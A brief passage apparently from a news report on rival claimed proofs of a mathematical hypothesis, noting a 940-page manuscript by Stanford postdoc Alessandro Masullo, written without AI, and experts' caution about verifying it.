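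Any proof of the hypothesis may also be hard to explain, whether or not AI produced it. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher there, that also claims to prove a general form of the hypothesis. Vakil says Masullo wrote it without AI. Brian Conrad, also a mathematician at Stanford, had already spent months examining it, and many experts were still withholding judgment.
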